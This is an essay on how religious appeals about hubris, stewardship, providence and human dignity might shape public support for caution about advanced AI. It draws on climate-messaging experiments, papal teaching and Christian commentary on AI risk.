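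Competition can put the most overconfident developer in front even if engineers are no prouder than anyone else. Suppose a planned AI system has a 20% chance of escaping control, and five companies estimate the risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. If each company would build the system only if its own estimate were below 10%, the one that estimated 5% would go ahead, even though the average estimate is correct. A preacher can therefore warn that whoever builds such a system has probably underestimated the danger, without accusing engineers in general of pride.

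An accusation of hubris does not show how likely a disaster is, since both arrogant and humble people can succeed or cause accidents. Even if hubris were proven to double the risk, the right response would depend on whether the risk rose from one in a million to two in a million or from 10% to 20%. Mizrahi's questions have the same limit because they concern what *could* happen, not how likely it is. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (Dreiman and Green, 2025) uses his questions but concedes that someone could answer yes to them for many, if not all, technologies.

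Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) make a related objection in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, which discusses artificial organisms. A scientist who creates a bacterium to make a medicine need not be arrogant or take undue risks, so critics should judge each project separately. They reject the reply that nobody can assess the risks case by case. People can easily tell, they argue, that breeding cattle is safer than breeding cholera.

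That answer is weaker for the most advanced AI. Developers only partly understand their systems, as Leo XIV notes. They cannot always tell in advance which ones will be dangerous, so caution about the whole class makes more sense.

People have also used the charge of playing God against useful medicine. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* recounts that when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, critics said her birth usurped God's role. An article in New Ideal, published by the Ayn Rand Institute, says nineteenth-century religious critics opposed anaesthesia because they believed God meant women to suffer in childbirth. Its writer concludes that if controlling nature to improve human life is playing God, people should do it more often.

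Some religious speakers want to condemn reproductive technology and AI together. *How Tech Tempts Us to Play God with Birth and Death*, an essay republished by The Aquila Report, applies the phrase "play God" both to creating life in a laboratory and to AI "seances" with the dead. This position is consistent, but it may alienate parents in the congregation who had their children through IVF. Researchers who test a hubris message about AI should also ask about vaccines and IVF, in case the message raises support for AI limits while lowering trust in medicine.

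Talk of gods may also make AI companies seem more important than they are. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology "prophets" promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. A preacher who says companies are building a god risks repeating those companies' advertising.

Calling AI an idol can lead listeners to underestimate its dangers. Idols in the Bible are usually powerless, and Psalm 115 mocks them for having mouths that cannot speak and hands that cannot feel. A congregation that knows the psalm may conclude that AI is a fraud and therefore harmless. A speaker who uses the word "idol" should explain that AI, unlike the idols in the psalm, can speak, and that it can do damage whether or not anyone worships it.

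### Invention as a share in God's work

Many theologians would reject the idea that creating new things intrudes on God's role. In paragraph 111, Leo XIV tells AI developers that technological innovation "can represent human participation in the divine act of creation". Mere Orthodoxy's *Science and the Limits of the Possible* makes a similar Protestant argument from Genesis 1:28, where God tells humans to fill the earth and subdue it. The article treats developing the earth as continuing God's creative work. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* notes that some theologians call humans "co-creators" and do not object to genetic engineering as such.

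An AI company could quote paragraph 111 as a blessing on its work, but Leo XIV says that developers "therefore" bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility, and he asks them to make sure that what they cultivate is a genuine good. In paragraph 106 he describes caution, and sometimes a slower pace, as care for the human family. On this view, a developer who rushes an unsafe system into use is failing at the work God shared with him, which is a more precise criticism than saying he should never have started.

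Dreiman and Green show how to turn the charge of playing God into practical demands. Writing about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), they ask for rules that improve human control, knowledge and benevolence. For AI, such rules could require developers to prove they can shut a system down, let outsiders test it before release, and accept limits on who may use it and for what.

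A speaker can condemn recklessness without condemning invention by naming the reckless act. They might say, "God made us able to invent, and we thank him for the medicines people have discovered. But nobody has the right to release a machine they cannot control and leave everyone else to bear the risk." This message uses the charges about knowledge and power, which secular listeners can also accept, and leaves out the claim that only God may create a mind.

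The speaker can check the wording by substituting another technology for AI. The criticism applies to a company that releases a dangerous virus from its laboratory, but not to a vaccine that has passed its trials. An engineer could still reply that his company does control its systems. He and the preacher would then be arguing about test results, which other people can check, rather than about his pride.

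## Messages about stewardship and who controls the future

A stewardship message is about what the listeners themselves owe to God, who has entrusted the world to them, so a preacher can use it without accusing engineers of pride. But many listeners also believe that God controls the future or has revealed how the world will end, and either belief could make a warning about human extinction seem pointless.

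### Managers, tenants and trustees

Eom and Ng (2023), in *The Potential of Religion for Promoting Sustainability*, argue that belief in stewardship can lead religious people to support protecting the environment. Jews and Christians usually trace this belief to two verses. In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first humans to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals. In Genesis 2:15, God puts Adam in a garden to work it and keep it, and the Hebrew verb for "keep" can also mean "guard". Readers who take the two verses together see humans as managers working for an owner, though the first verse alone might suggest that people can do as they like with the planet. In Leviticus 25:23, God also tells the Israelites that the land is his and that they are only his tenants.

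Muslims have a similar idea. In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. The word can mean a successor or deputy, and many modern Muslims understand it as a trustee. In another verse (33:72), the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust God offers them, and humans accept it. *Environmentalism in the Face of Impending Global Divine Judgment* (2023), a Seventh-day Adventist paper, cites a third verse (6:141) as advice against waste. It also lists the Jewish ban on needless destruction (*bal tashchit*), the Jewish sabbatical year (*shmita*) and the Hindu belief that harming the environment may have karmic consequences.

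### From keeping a garden to slowing down AI

The case for caution depends on the difference between an owner and a trustee. A man may bet his own house at good odds, but not one he is looking after for his sister's children. If the world belongs to God and later generations also have a claim on it, people alive today have no right to stake it on faster economic growth or even better medicine. Small risks also add up over time. If every generation took a 5% risk of ending humanity, humanity would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations (0.95¹⁰).

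People can also use the idea of stewardship to argue for building AI. In paragraph 9 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls scientific discoveries "talents entrusted to humanity so that they may bear fruit". He is referring to a parable in Matthew 25, in which a master leaves large sums of money with three servants. The master praises the two who trade with the money and double it, and condemns the one who buries his share. An AI company could argue that pausing development would be like burying the money.

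A preacher could reply that the two good servants risked only the money entrusted to them. If they had lost it, the master would still have had his estate. The parable supports building useful AI, but it gives little support to a company that wants to build a system it may not be able to control.

Paragraph 106 is the encyclical's clearest case for going slowly. Leo writes that prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" are "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", because the technology often grows faster than the awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions that people need to govern it.

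The word "adopting" matters to a campaigner who wants AI companies to stop training more powerful systems, because a hospital could wait five years before using AI for diagnosis while the companies kept building at full speed. Paragraphs 107 and 110 are more useful to that campaigner. In them, Leo asks for political involvement that can slow things down "when everything is accelerating", and criticises the race for ever more powerful algorithms. He also describes AI as an environment in which people already live and as a new dimension of "our common home", a phrase Catholics know from the Church's teaching on ecology.

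### "God would not allow it"

Some American Christians have used God's control of the future as a reason not to worry about climate change. Kane and Perry, in *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth’s Future Saps Their Concern*, quote the Republican congressman Tim Walberg, who told a town hall meeting in 2017 that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it". They also quote William Wolfe, a Southern Baptist activist, who wrote in 2022 that the world will end when God decides, "and not a moment before".

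Someone could apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. God controls the future and will not let humans bring the world to an end before the time he has chosen.
2. If AI killed everyone, humans would have brought the world to an end before that time.
3. Therefore AI will not kill everyone.
4. Therefore nobody needs to do anything about it.

Belief in the end times can lead to the same inaction for a different reason. Believers who think the Bible foretells the end of the world may see prevention as futile, or even as resistance to God. A churchgoer in a focus group described by Religion Dispatches said she didn't want polar bears to die, but that their deaths were part of the world ending "like it's supposed to".

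The first premise is narrower than it seems. In Genesis 9, God promises never again to destroy the earth with a flood. Some Christians find in the Bible a broader promise that humanity will survive until Christ returns. Even that promise would not rule out a disaster that killed billions of people, or a permanent loss of human control over machines. The Black Death killed tens of millions of people, many of them devout. A speaker whose audience considers extinction impossible could therefore talk about mass death or loss of control without asking anyone to give up a belief about prophecy.

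The step from 3 to 4 is also faulty. Ancient philosophers called it the lazy argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you did. In the same way, God may intend to save humanity from dangerous AI through people who insist on safety tests.

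The Bible contains a close parallel in Acts 27, where an angel promises Paul that everyone aboard his ship will survive a storm. When the sailors try to escape in a small boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. He trusts the promise and still treats the sailors' help as necessary. Muhammad makes the same point in a well-known hadith (a report of his words or deeds). When a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or trust in God, Muhammad tells him to do both.

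Leo XIV takes a similar view of providence. He writes that God will bless every authentic human effort to cooperate with him for good, and urges people to pray, plan wisely and work perseveringly, as Nehemiah did. Leo assigns everyone "their own section of the wall", including scientists, entrepreneurs and legislators. He says most people are watching the changes from afar and "merely hoping for the best", and sees this as a reason to begin asking where humanity is going.

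These replies show only that belief in God's control is compatible with acting to prevent disasters. The best evidence on how believers reason in practice comes from research on climate change.

### An experiment on who controls Earth's future

Kane and Perry began with a PRRI survey of more than 5,300 Americans. People who agreed more strongly that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less likely to see climate change as a major crisis, think humans cause it or support policies against it. The link remained after the researchers controlled for religious, political and demographic characteristics, but it was a correlation and doesn't show that the belief caused these views.

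They then ran a national experiment with more than 3,300 adults, randomly assigning each person to read one of two invented articles or no article. In one, scholars from several religions agreed that God, not humans, would decide what happens to Earth's climate. In the other, the scholars agreed that humans, not God, were in control. The first article cited the creation of humans in God's image as evidence that God is responsible for the planet's future. Many preachers use the same teaching to warn about AI, but here it was presented as a reason for humans to leave things to God.

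Compared with readers of the article about human control, readers of the article about God's control were significantly less likely to:

- see climate change as a major problem or crisis;
- think that policy must address it;
- ask for information about the climate from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government science agency.

The title of Kane and Perry's account suggests that the message about God reduced people's concern, but a gap between the two groups of readers could also arise because the article about human control increased concern. Suppose a climate law is supported by 60% of people who read neither article, 59.6% of those who read about God's control and 64% of those who read about human control. Support differs by 4.4 points between the two groups of readers, but the article about God has lowered it by only 0.4 points.

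The real results may be similar. Kane and Perry report that the message about human control had the stronger influence, but their account gives no effect sizes. Sarkar and Coppock reanalysed two of the six policy questions, on funding for renewable energy and limits on carbon dioxide. Among 2,009 people who read either the article about God's control or nothing, the article lowered support by an estimated 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error was 1.4, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2. The article's effect on concern or interest in information may have been larger.

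Telling people that God is in control may do little harm, perhaps because many have heard it before. Telling them that humans are in control seems to do more good, but few pastors could repeat a message that denies God's control. They would need to say that God rules the world but has made people responsible for this part of it. Kane and Perry's experiment did not test that message.

### Experiments with stewardship messages

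According to The Monastery, a religious website reporting on a Pew survey, 92% of highly religious Americans believe that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth, but only 42% call climate change a serious problem. At least half of them therefore accept the duty without seeing climate change as a serious problem. Reminding these people of their duty of stewardship may not change their minds, since they already accept it and doubt the danger.

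Eom, Tok and colleagues (2021), in *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support*, examined belief in stewardship and belief in a controlling God together in three studies of 1,970 American Christians. They proposed that the two beliefs have opposite effects on guilt about the environment. Belief in stewardship is associated with more guilt and belief in a controlling God with less, and people who feel more guilt give more support to environmental causes. The same person can hold both beliefs, which may explain why devout people as a group often look about as green as others.

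The first two studies were correlational. In the third, an experiment, some participants read biblical passages about caring for the land, while a comparison group read about why Pluto is no longer a planet. The biblical group read that they must "bear the guilt" for their sins if human actions destroyed the land, so any rise in reported guilt could come partly from people repeating what they had just read.

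Ng and Eom (2023), in *Religious stewardship and pro-environmental action*, divided 604 American Christians into three groups. One watched a video about the human responsibility to care for God's creation, another received a more generic religious message, and the third was a control group. The stewardship video increased guilt and anger about environmental problems, and people who felt more of these emotions were more likely to sign a petition. The generic message had no significant effect on policy support. This suggests that the duty matters more than religious language alone. However, no group heard about a secular duty, so the study cannot show whether mentioning God helped.

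In *Moral Frames and Climate Change Policy Attitudes*, Severson and Coleman (2015) compared a religious and a secular argument for protecting the environment. The religious text based a "Biblical duty" on humans being stewards of God's creation. The secular text based a "moral duty" on humans sharing the world with all human and non-human life. The texts were otherwise nearly identical. They concluded that the religious version was ineffective and the secular one effective.

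The religious and secular texts may have worked equally well, although the original study's conclusion sounds discouraging for preachers. In Sarkar and Coppock's reanalysis, the religious text raised support for climate policies by 5.4 points compared with no message. That was 1.1 points less than the secular text, which implies an effect of about 6.5 points for the secular text. With only about 50 people in each group, chance alone could make one of these effects statistically significant and the other not.

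The table shows Sarkar and Coppock's estimates, in points out of 100, for four of the climate and environment experiments they reanalysed. In one, a 2019 study, Goldberg and colleagues gave an almost entirely Christian sample a text about the Garden of Eden, the parable of the talents and the duty to care for God's creation.

| Experiment | Message | Compared with | People | Effect (standard error) |
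|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | Stewardship | No message | 1,720 | +1.7 (0.5) |
| Eom and colleagues | Stewardship | Article on Pluto | 445 | +0.7 (1.8) |
| Severson and Coleman | Stewardship | No message | 100 | +5.4 (4.7) |
| Severson and Coleman | Stewardship | Secular duty | 105 | −1.1 (4.6) |
| Kane and Perry | God in control | No message | 2,009 | −0.4 (1.4) |

Only Goldberg and colleagues' estimate is clearly different from zero, and it is close to the 1-point average for religious messages on all subjects. The estimate was similar for people who attended services weekly (1.9 points) and those who attended less often (1.5). The outcome was also undemanding, since participants only had to say how high a priority the government should give environmental protection.

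Nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments exactly, which is the kind of test that the experiments on God and AI advice failed. Some results do recur in other studies. Both papers by Eom and his co-authors report the emotional route from stewardship through guilt, but no independent team has confirmed it yet. Several surveys link belief in God's control to less concern or less support for action. The claim that a religious appeal does worse than a secular one has the weakest support, since the direct comparison shows no clear difference.

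### What end-times belief predicts

In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that believers in Christian end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies against global warming. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* quotes their estimate that belief in the Second Coming lowers the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act "by more than 12 percent". Barker and Bearce's explanation is that people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to support policies whose benefits arrive late.

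Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* calls it absurd to conclude that people who expect Christ's return probably don't care about future generations. A Christian can expect Christ to return and still want him to find the world in good order. This shows that the belief doesn't have to cause apathy, but not whether it often does.

Politics is a more serious complication. *An (Un)Holy Trinity* reports that believers and nonbelievers differ in their distress about climate change, but that the differences disappear after controlling for left–right political orientation. Djupe and Burge, in *Divine attribution?*, write that five decades of research have produced little consensus on how religion relates to environmental attitudes, and that religious beliefs about nature are less stable than researchers had assumed. If people's answers about God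 and nature change easily, an association measured once is a poor basis for predicting how they will respond to a sermon.

More recent research includes AI. Matthew Billet and colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world among Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes these beliefs as surprisingly common across North America. According to the German broadcaster DW, about one in three Americans considers an apocalypse personal and imminent.

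Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks such as AI as more severe and want to take costly action to stop them. But Particle News' *Study finds apocalyptic beliefs widespread in North America* reports that people who thought God would determine the end were less likely to support preventive measures on emerging technologies, pandemics, climate change and nuclear conflict. An evangelical who expects Christ to return soon may hold both beliefs, and one could make her more willing to support action on AI while the other makes her less willing. Pollsters who ask only whether people believe in the end times would miss these opposing effects.

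### How AI differs from climate change

The argument that God would not allow a disaster applies to AI as easily as to climate change, and Billet's results suggest that some people may already apply it to new technologies. In several other ways, though, AI should be easier for a preacher to talk about than climate change.

*Divine attribution* argues that religion influences support for climate action only among people who reject the human causes of climate change. Nobody disputes that people built AI, so if the same pattern held for AI, religious beliefs would make little difference to support for regulation. However, a listener can accept that companies built AI and still doubt that it could escape their control.

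AI has identifiable makers, which also changes who feels responsible for it. Most churchgoers drive cars or heat their homes, so a sermon on climate change can make them feel guilty about their own behaviour, but very few of them train AI systems. A stewardship message about AI may therefore have to appeal more to anger at negligent companies than to guilt, and a sermon adapted from one on climate change may not have the same emotional effect.

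AI risks also have a shorter time horizon than climate change. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that Christ will return and end history. She would then see only an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that anyone will be here to benefit from a climate policy that takes 50 years to work. For a safety rule that prevents an AI disaster in five years, the chance is 77% (0.95⁵). If Barker and Bearce are right about why she is indifferent to climate policy, she would have much less reason to ignore AI.

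Many climate findings may reflect party loyalty as much as theology. If so, they have little bearing on AI as it stands, because churches have no long partisan history on AI and American Republicans and Democrats are about equally concerned about it. This lack of partisan division is an advantage, but it may not last. Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

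A preacher can find a command to care for the land in Genesis, but the Bible has no verse about AI. A preacher who talks about AI as a matter of stewardship therefore has to explain that God has entrusted the human family to people, as Leo does in paragraph 106, and that AI could harm it.

AI also fits some prophecies better than climate change does. In Revelation 13, an image of a beast speaks, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Readers who expect these events literally may see AI and digital surveillance as the means. For example, the prophecy ministry Endtime Ministries listed under "Prophecy in the News" *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks*, which covers a warning by the mathematician and Christian apologist John Lennox about surveillance and totalitarian control. Such readers may already believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that a law could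 stop it.

A speaker could answer both confident and fatalistic listeners by saying, "God holds the future, and nobody knows the day he has chosen. Until then he has put other people's lives in our hands. We must not let companies gamble with them." Listeners don't have to give up a belief about God's control to accept the first sentence. Researchers could test the message against the same appeal without any mention of God and a message that says only that God is in control, with a fourth group that reads nothing.

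### Christian responses in September 2026

In early September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automated development of advanced AI. Christian writers and experts soon responded. Editors chose whom to publish or interview, so the responses are examples of arguments that Christians made and don't show how common each one was.

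Commentators disagreed about whether to trust AI companies that call for caution. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies doing so just as their investments looked shaky. He pointed out that people outside the companies had urged caution for years, and accepted that AI "potentially endangers much". By contrast, Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, told Gina Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment.

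The evangelical writer Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, distinguished the messengers' character from the truth of their warnings. This distinction is useful to listeners who dislike AI executives, since an unpleasant person can still give an accurate warning. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes an AI system that answers questions about Catholic teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". He sells AI himself, though a slowdown at the largest companies might not harm a business like his.

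Others objected to the prediction itself. David Watts, a biophysicist, told Evangelicals Now that the belief in inevitable superintelligence is "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". But someone can reject materialism and still fear a machine that plans better than people do. Watts also suggested that superintelligent robots, if they ever existed, would probably split into factions and threaten one another with destruction, but such a conflict could also endanger the humans living among them.

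Few of these responses depended on stewardship or on God's control of the future. Mike Jackson, the Baptist minister who compared AI to Babel, found hope in the story because it reminds people of "God's continuing plans for humanity". The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) gives the final word to Jesus Christ and asks how Christians can use AI to spread the gospel. A reader could take each message as encouragement to work for safer AI or as a reason to leave the problem to God.

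Two other articles focus on human choices. Patheos' *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026) rejects the comparison with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and points instead to "the humans holding the keys". The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026) argues that AI is adding strain to an already unstable international system, and that the world lacks "time for wisdom". This argument is close to the reason Leo gives in paragraph 106 for a slower pace, and readers could accept it whatever they believe about the end of the world.

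## Human dignity as common ground against transhumanism

Unlike a stewardship message, an appeal to human dignity doesn't have to mention God. It might therefore unite believers with secular critics of technologists who hope to improve on humanity or replace it, since the two groups can oppose these technologists for different reasons.

| Step | Theological argument | Secular argument |
|---|---|---|
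| First premise | God made every human in his image. | Every human is a person, with purposes of their own. |
| Second premise | Nobody may discard a bearer of God's image or use one as material for their own plans. | Nobody may trade a person for something else or use a person merely as a means. |
| Conclusion | Nobody may replace humans or treat them as raw material. | Nobody may replace humans or treat them as raw material. |

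The secular argument comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who contrasted dignity with price. If something has a price, an equivalent can take its place, as when a factory swaps a worn pump for a new one. A person has no equivalent, so even a wiser and happier successor would not make up for her death.

The two arguments don't cover exactly the same beings. Like any account based on a capacity, the secular one has difficulty including newborns, who have no purposes yet. It could also include a future machine that had purposes.

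Kantian and religious views of dignity also differ over whether machines may peacefully replace humans. If people freely chose to have no more children and left the earth to machines, nobody would have killed or used anyone, so Kant's rule would give little reason to object. A believer could still say that God gave humans a place they have no right to give up.

### Agreeing without asking why

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, thought people could agree on what to do while disagreeing about the reasons. The Catholic Herald recounts his story of people with opposed ideologies who had drafted a list of human rights together and said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Its first article states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and gives no religious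 reason. Brazil had proposed adding that humans are made in God's image, but the phrase was dropped during the negotiations. In paragraph 123 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV praises the Declaration for giving people a "shared language" for human dignity.

The history is less tidy than Maritain's story. According to the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, surveyed between 150 and 170 people and institutions in spring 1947, looking for common philosophical principles for the Declaration. About 60 replied, including Mahatma Gandhi and scholars who wrote about Hindu and Confucian ideas. The British art historian Herbert Read doubted that words like "rights" could be used in different countries without misunderstanding. That December, the UN commission responsible for the Declaration voted 8 to 4 not to distribute UNESCO's report or use it in the drafting.

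First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* gives Maritain more credit, arguing that people working on the Declaration adopted his approach to disagreement. They may have done so without using the report. The governments agreed on a text even though their philosophers had not agreed on its foundations. Julian Huxley, who launched the survey as UNESCO's first director-general, later popularised the word "transhumanism", so a person can care about human rights and also want to improve human nature.

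The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, studied how people settle legal disputes when they disagree about basic principles. They agree on the result and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper question. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this helps keep diverse societies stable and lets people show one another respect.

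*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also discusses the reverse kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" without settling what it requires. Such agreement can conceal large disagreements about particular cases, as an entry in the online Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out.

A priest and an atheist could both agree that AI must respect human dignity, but that statement is too abstract to establish what they have agreed to. They could also agree on a specific requirement, such as that companies must show that they can shut a system down before they release it.

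In 2025, American religious groups jointly opposed a provision in a congressional bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025), a commentary republished by the Seventh-day Adventist Church, describes a letter of protest to Senate leaders from groups that included the National Association of Evangelicals and Mormon Women for Ethical Government. The political strategist Steve Bannon also put pressure on senators, who removed the provision. Other groups opposed it too, so nobody can say how much the religious groups contributed, but they didn't need a shared theory of human nature to work together.

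### What Leo XIV objects to in transhumanism

Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115 to 128 of the encyclical. He compares them to an archipelago because they are separate but share assumptions about the central role of technology and the wish to transcend human limits. He says transhumanists want to enhance human performance, while the more radical posthumanists expect humans to merge with machines and enter a new evolutionary stage. He thinks even speculative ideas like these matter because they influence political and economic choices.

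He says in paragraph 117 that the key issue is the vision behind a technology, not its use as such. He argues that people who see the human being as something to perfect or surpass will more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. They may then start to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable.

A secular reader can accept this argument, but it is a prediction about how attitudes change, and Leo gives little evidence for it. A transhumanist could reply that opticians have corrected poor eyesight for centuries without leading people to despise the blind. Leo's supporters could point to eugenics, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit.

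Leo also defends human limits. He writes in paragraphs 118 to 120 that compassion and generosity grow out of weakness and loss, and that eliminating all suffering would extinguish love and desire. He accepts that it is right to relieve suffering, so he is not objecting to ordinary medicine. But his argument doesn't show where medicine should stop. Even if grief is inseparable from love, a couple who lived long enough to be married for 150 years would not obviously love each other less than a couple married for 50.

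The last part of his case depends on Christian faith, so an atheist who agreed with him up to paragraph 117 could not accept it. In paragraphs 127 and 128 he says people can authentically become "more than human" by letting God's grace transform them. He shares the transhumanists' hope that people can go beyond their present nature, but thinks only God can fulfil it.

### Secular critics of transhumanism

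*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, defends transhumanism against several well-known critics. One of them, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, worries that people whose parents chose their genes might feel less free to choose their own lives and would no longer have an equal relationship with the people who designed them. Bostrom answers that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a child whose parents gave her good health and many talents would have more options than most.

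His reply addresses the worry about freedom better than the one about equality. A woman may have plenty of options and still resent that her father chose her temperament. Whether designed children would feel this way is partly a factual question. Bostrom notes that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by IVF.

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks equal rights depend on an essential quality that all humans share and that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He calls it "Factor X", and he fears that people who stop believing in it will also stop believing that everyone is equal. His view resembles the image-of-God argument without God, though he doesn't say clearly what the quality is.

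The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi raise a more practical objection. They argue that a new posthuman species might consider ordinary humans fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent it. They were writing about genetic modification, but their objection is the closest of these to the fear of uncontrolled AI, because it concerns what a more powerful being might do to people.

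More recent critics focus on the technology industry. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements they see in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* calls transhumanism a variant of eugenics and a major reason why companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build human-level AI. Gómez-Marín's *The false religion of transhumanism* describes it as a religion disguised as a technological programme.

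Conservatives make similar complaints. In a speech reported in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025), Senator Josh Hawley said that transhumanists want to replace the common with something else, "which means replacing common people". Critics on the left and right can therefore both oppose transhumanism while disagreeing on most other issues.

They may not have described the enemy correctly. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything. One problem is that it groups people who want to build powerful AI quickly with people who want to stop them.

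### The best case for transhumanism

Bostrom separates two meanings of "dignity" and argues that posthumans (people or their descendants whose abilities far exceed those of present humans) could have both.

- Dignity as moral status is an inalienable right to a basic level of respect.
- Dignity as a quality is nobility or excellence, which some people have more of than others.

Bostrom sees no reason why extending full moral status to posthumans should lower anyone else's standing. Western societies once gave that status only to some men, and later extended it to women, men without property and people who were not white. In his view, a being's dignity depends on what it is and could become, not on how it came to exist.

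Bostrom also doubts that human nature is a good guide to what people should want, since it includes susceptibility to cancer and dementia and a capacity for genocide. To a hunter-gatherer, people who read, fly and live to 80 might already look posthuman, yet they have not lost their dignity. He adds that the degraded people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a favourite example of the critics, have been stunted by their rulers, not enhanced. He concludes that the best protection is to let individuals decide for themselves, within laws against harming others.

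First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* sums up Bostrom's view as the claim that nobody need fear a posthuman future if everyone agrees on equal dignity. But Bostrom asks for more than agreement. He writes that anyone creating a being able to take over the planet would have to ensure that it had "humane inclinations", and that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a superintelligence would be safer than not launching it. He wrote this in 2005 and called the scenario science fiction at the time.

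His answer to Annas and colleagues also doesn't extend to very powerful machines. He points out that the tallest 90% of people could gang up on the shortest 10% and kill or enslave them, but laws and institutions prevent it. Laws and institutions can do this because no tall person is strong enough to defy everyone else. A machine that could defeat all the world's police and armies would have no such reason to obey the law, so equal dignity in principle would not protect anyone from it.

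The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects to Bostrom's vision of the future itself. It criticizes him for drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity in a related essay without confronting Kolnai's warnings against such a posthuman world. No safety test could settle this dispute, which is about whether a life of vastly greater power and pleasure would be dignified.

Some transhumanists are religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, connects enhancement with the Latter-day Saint teaching that humans can become like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association sees technology as one way people can take part in God's renewal of creation. Members can argue that Christians already accept God's help through surgeons and vaccines, so they have no reason to rule out help through more advanced technology.

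Leo's supporters could reply that a longer life or a better memory doesn't make anyone more loving, which is the kind of change grace is supposed to bring. These associations are small and don't speak for their churches, but a preacher who treats transhumanism as a form of atheism may still be misdescribing someone in the congregation.

### Whether "dignity" is an empty word

In a 2003 editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept". As *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* recounts, she thought appeals to it were either vague restatements of more precise ideas or "mere slogans". She argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy (their right to make their own decisions). If she is right, the problem extends well beyond bioethics. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out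 that many national and international legal texts put dignity at their centre.

The psychologist Steven Pinker took up her argument in 2008 in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an attack on a 555-page report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He found that the contributors contradicted one another. Some wrote that slavery takes away a person's dignity, others that nothing can. He makes three complaints about the concept:

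- Dignity is relative, since people in different times and places find different things undignified.
- People willingly trade it for other goods, as when they undergo a colonoscopy.
- It can be harmful, because dictators and religious authorities punish people in the name of dignity.

Bostrom's distinction between dignity as a quality and dignity as moral status answers much of this. A patient in a hospital gown looks less composed, so he loses some of the quality, but he keeps his full moral status. A slave owner violates a slave's status without removing it, so the slave still has every right to better treatment. Pinker's examples of colonoscopies and pompous dictators are about the quality, while Leo's claim that dignity doesn't depend on anyone's abilities is about status.

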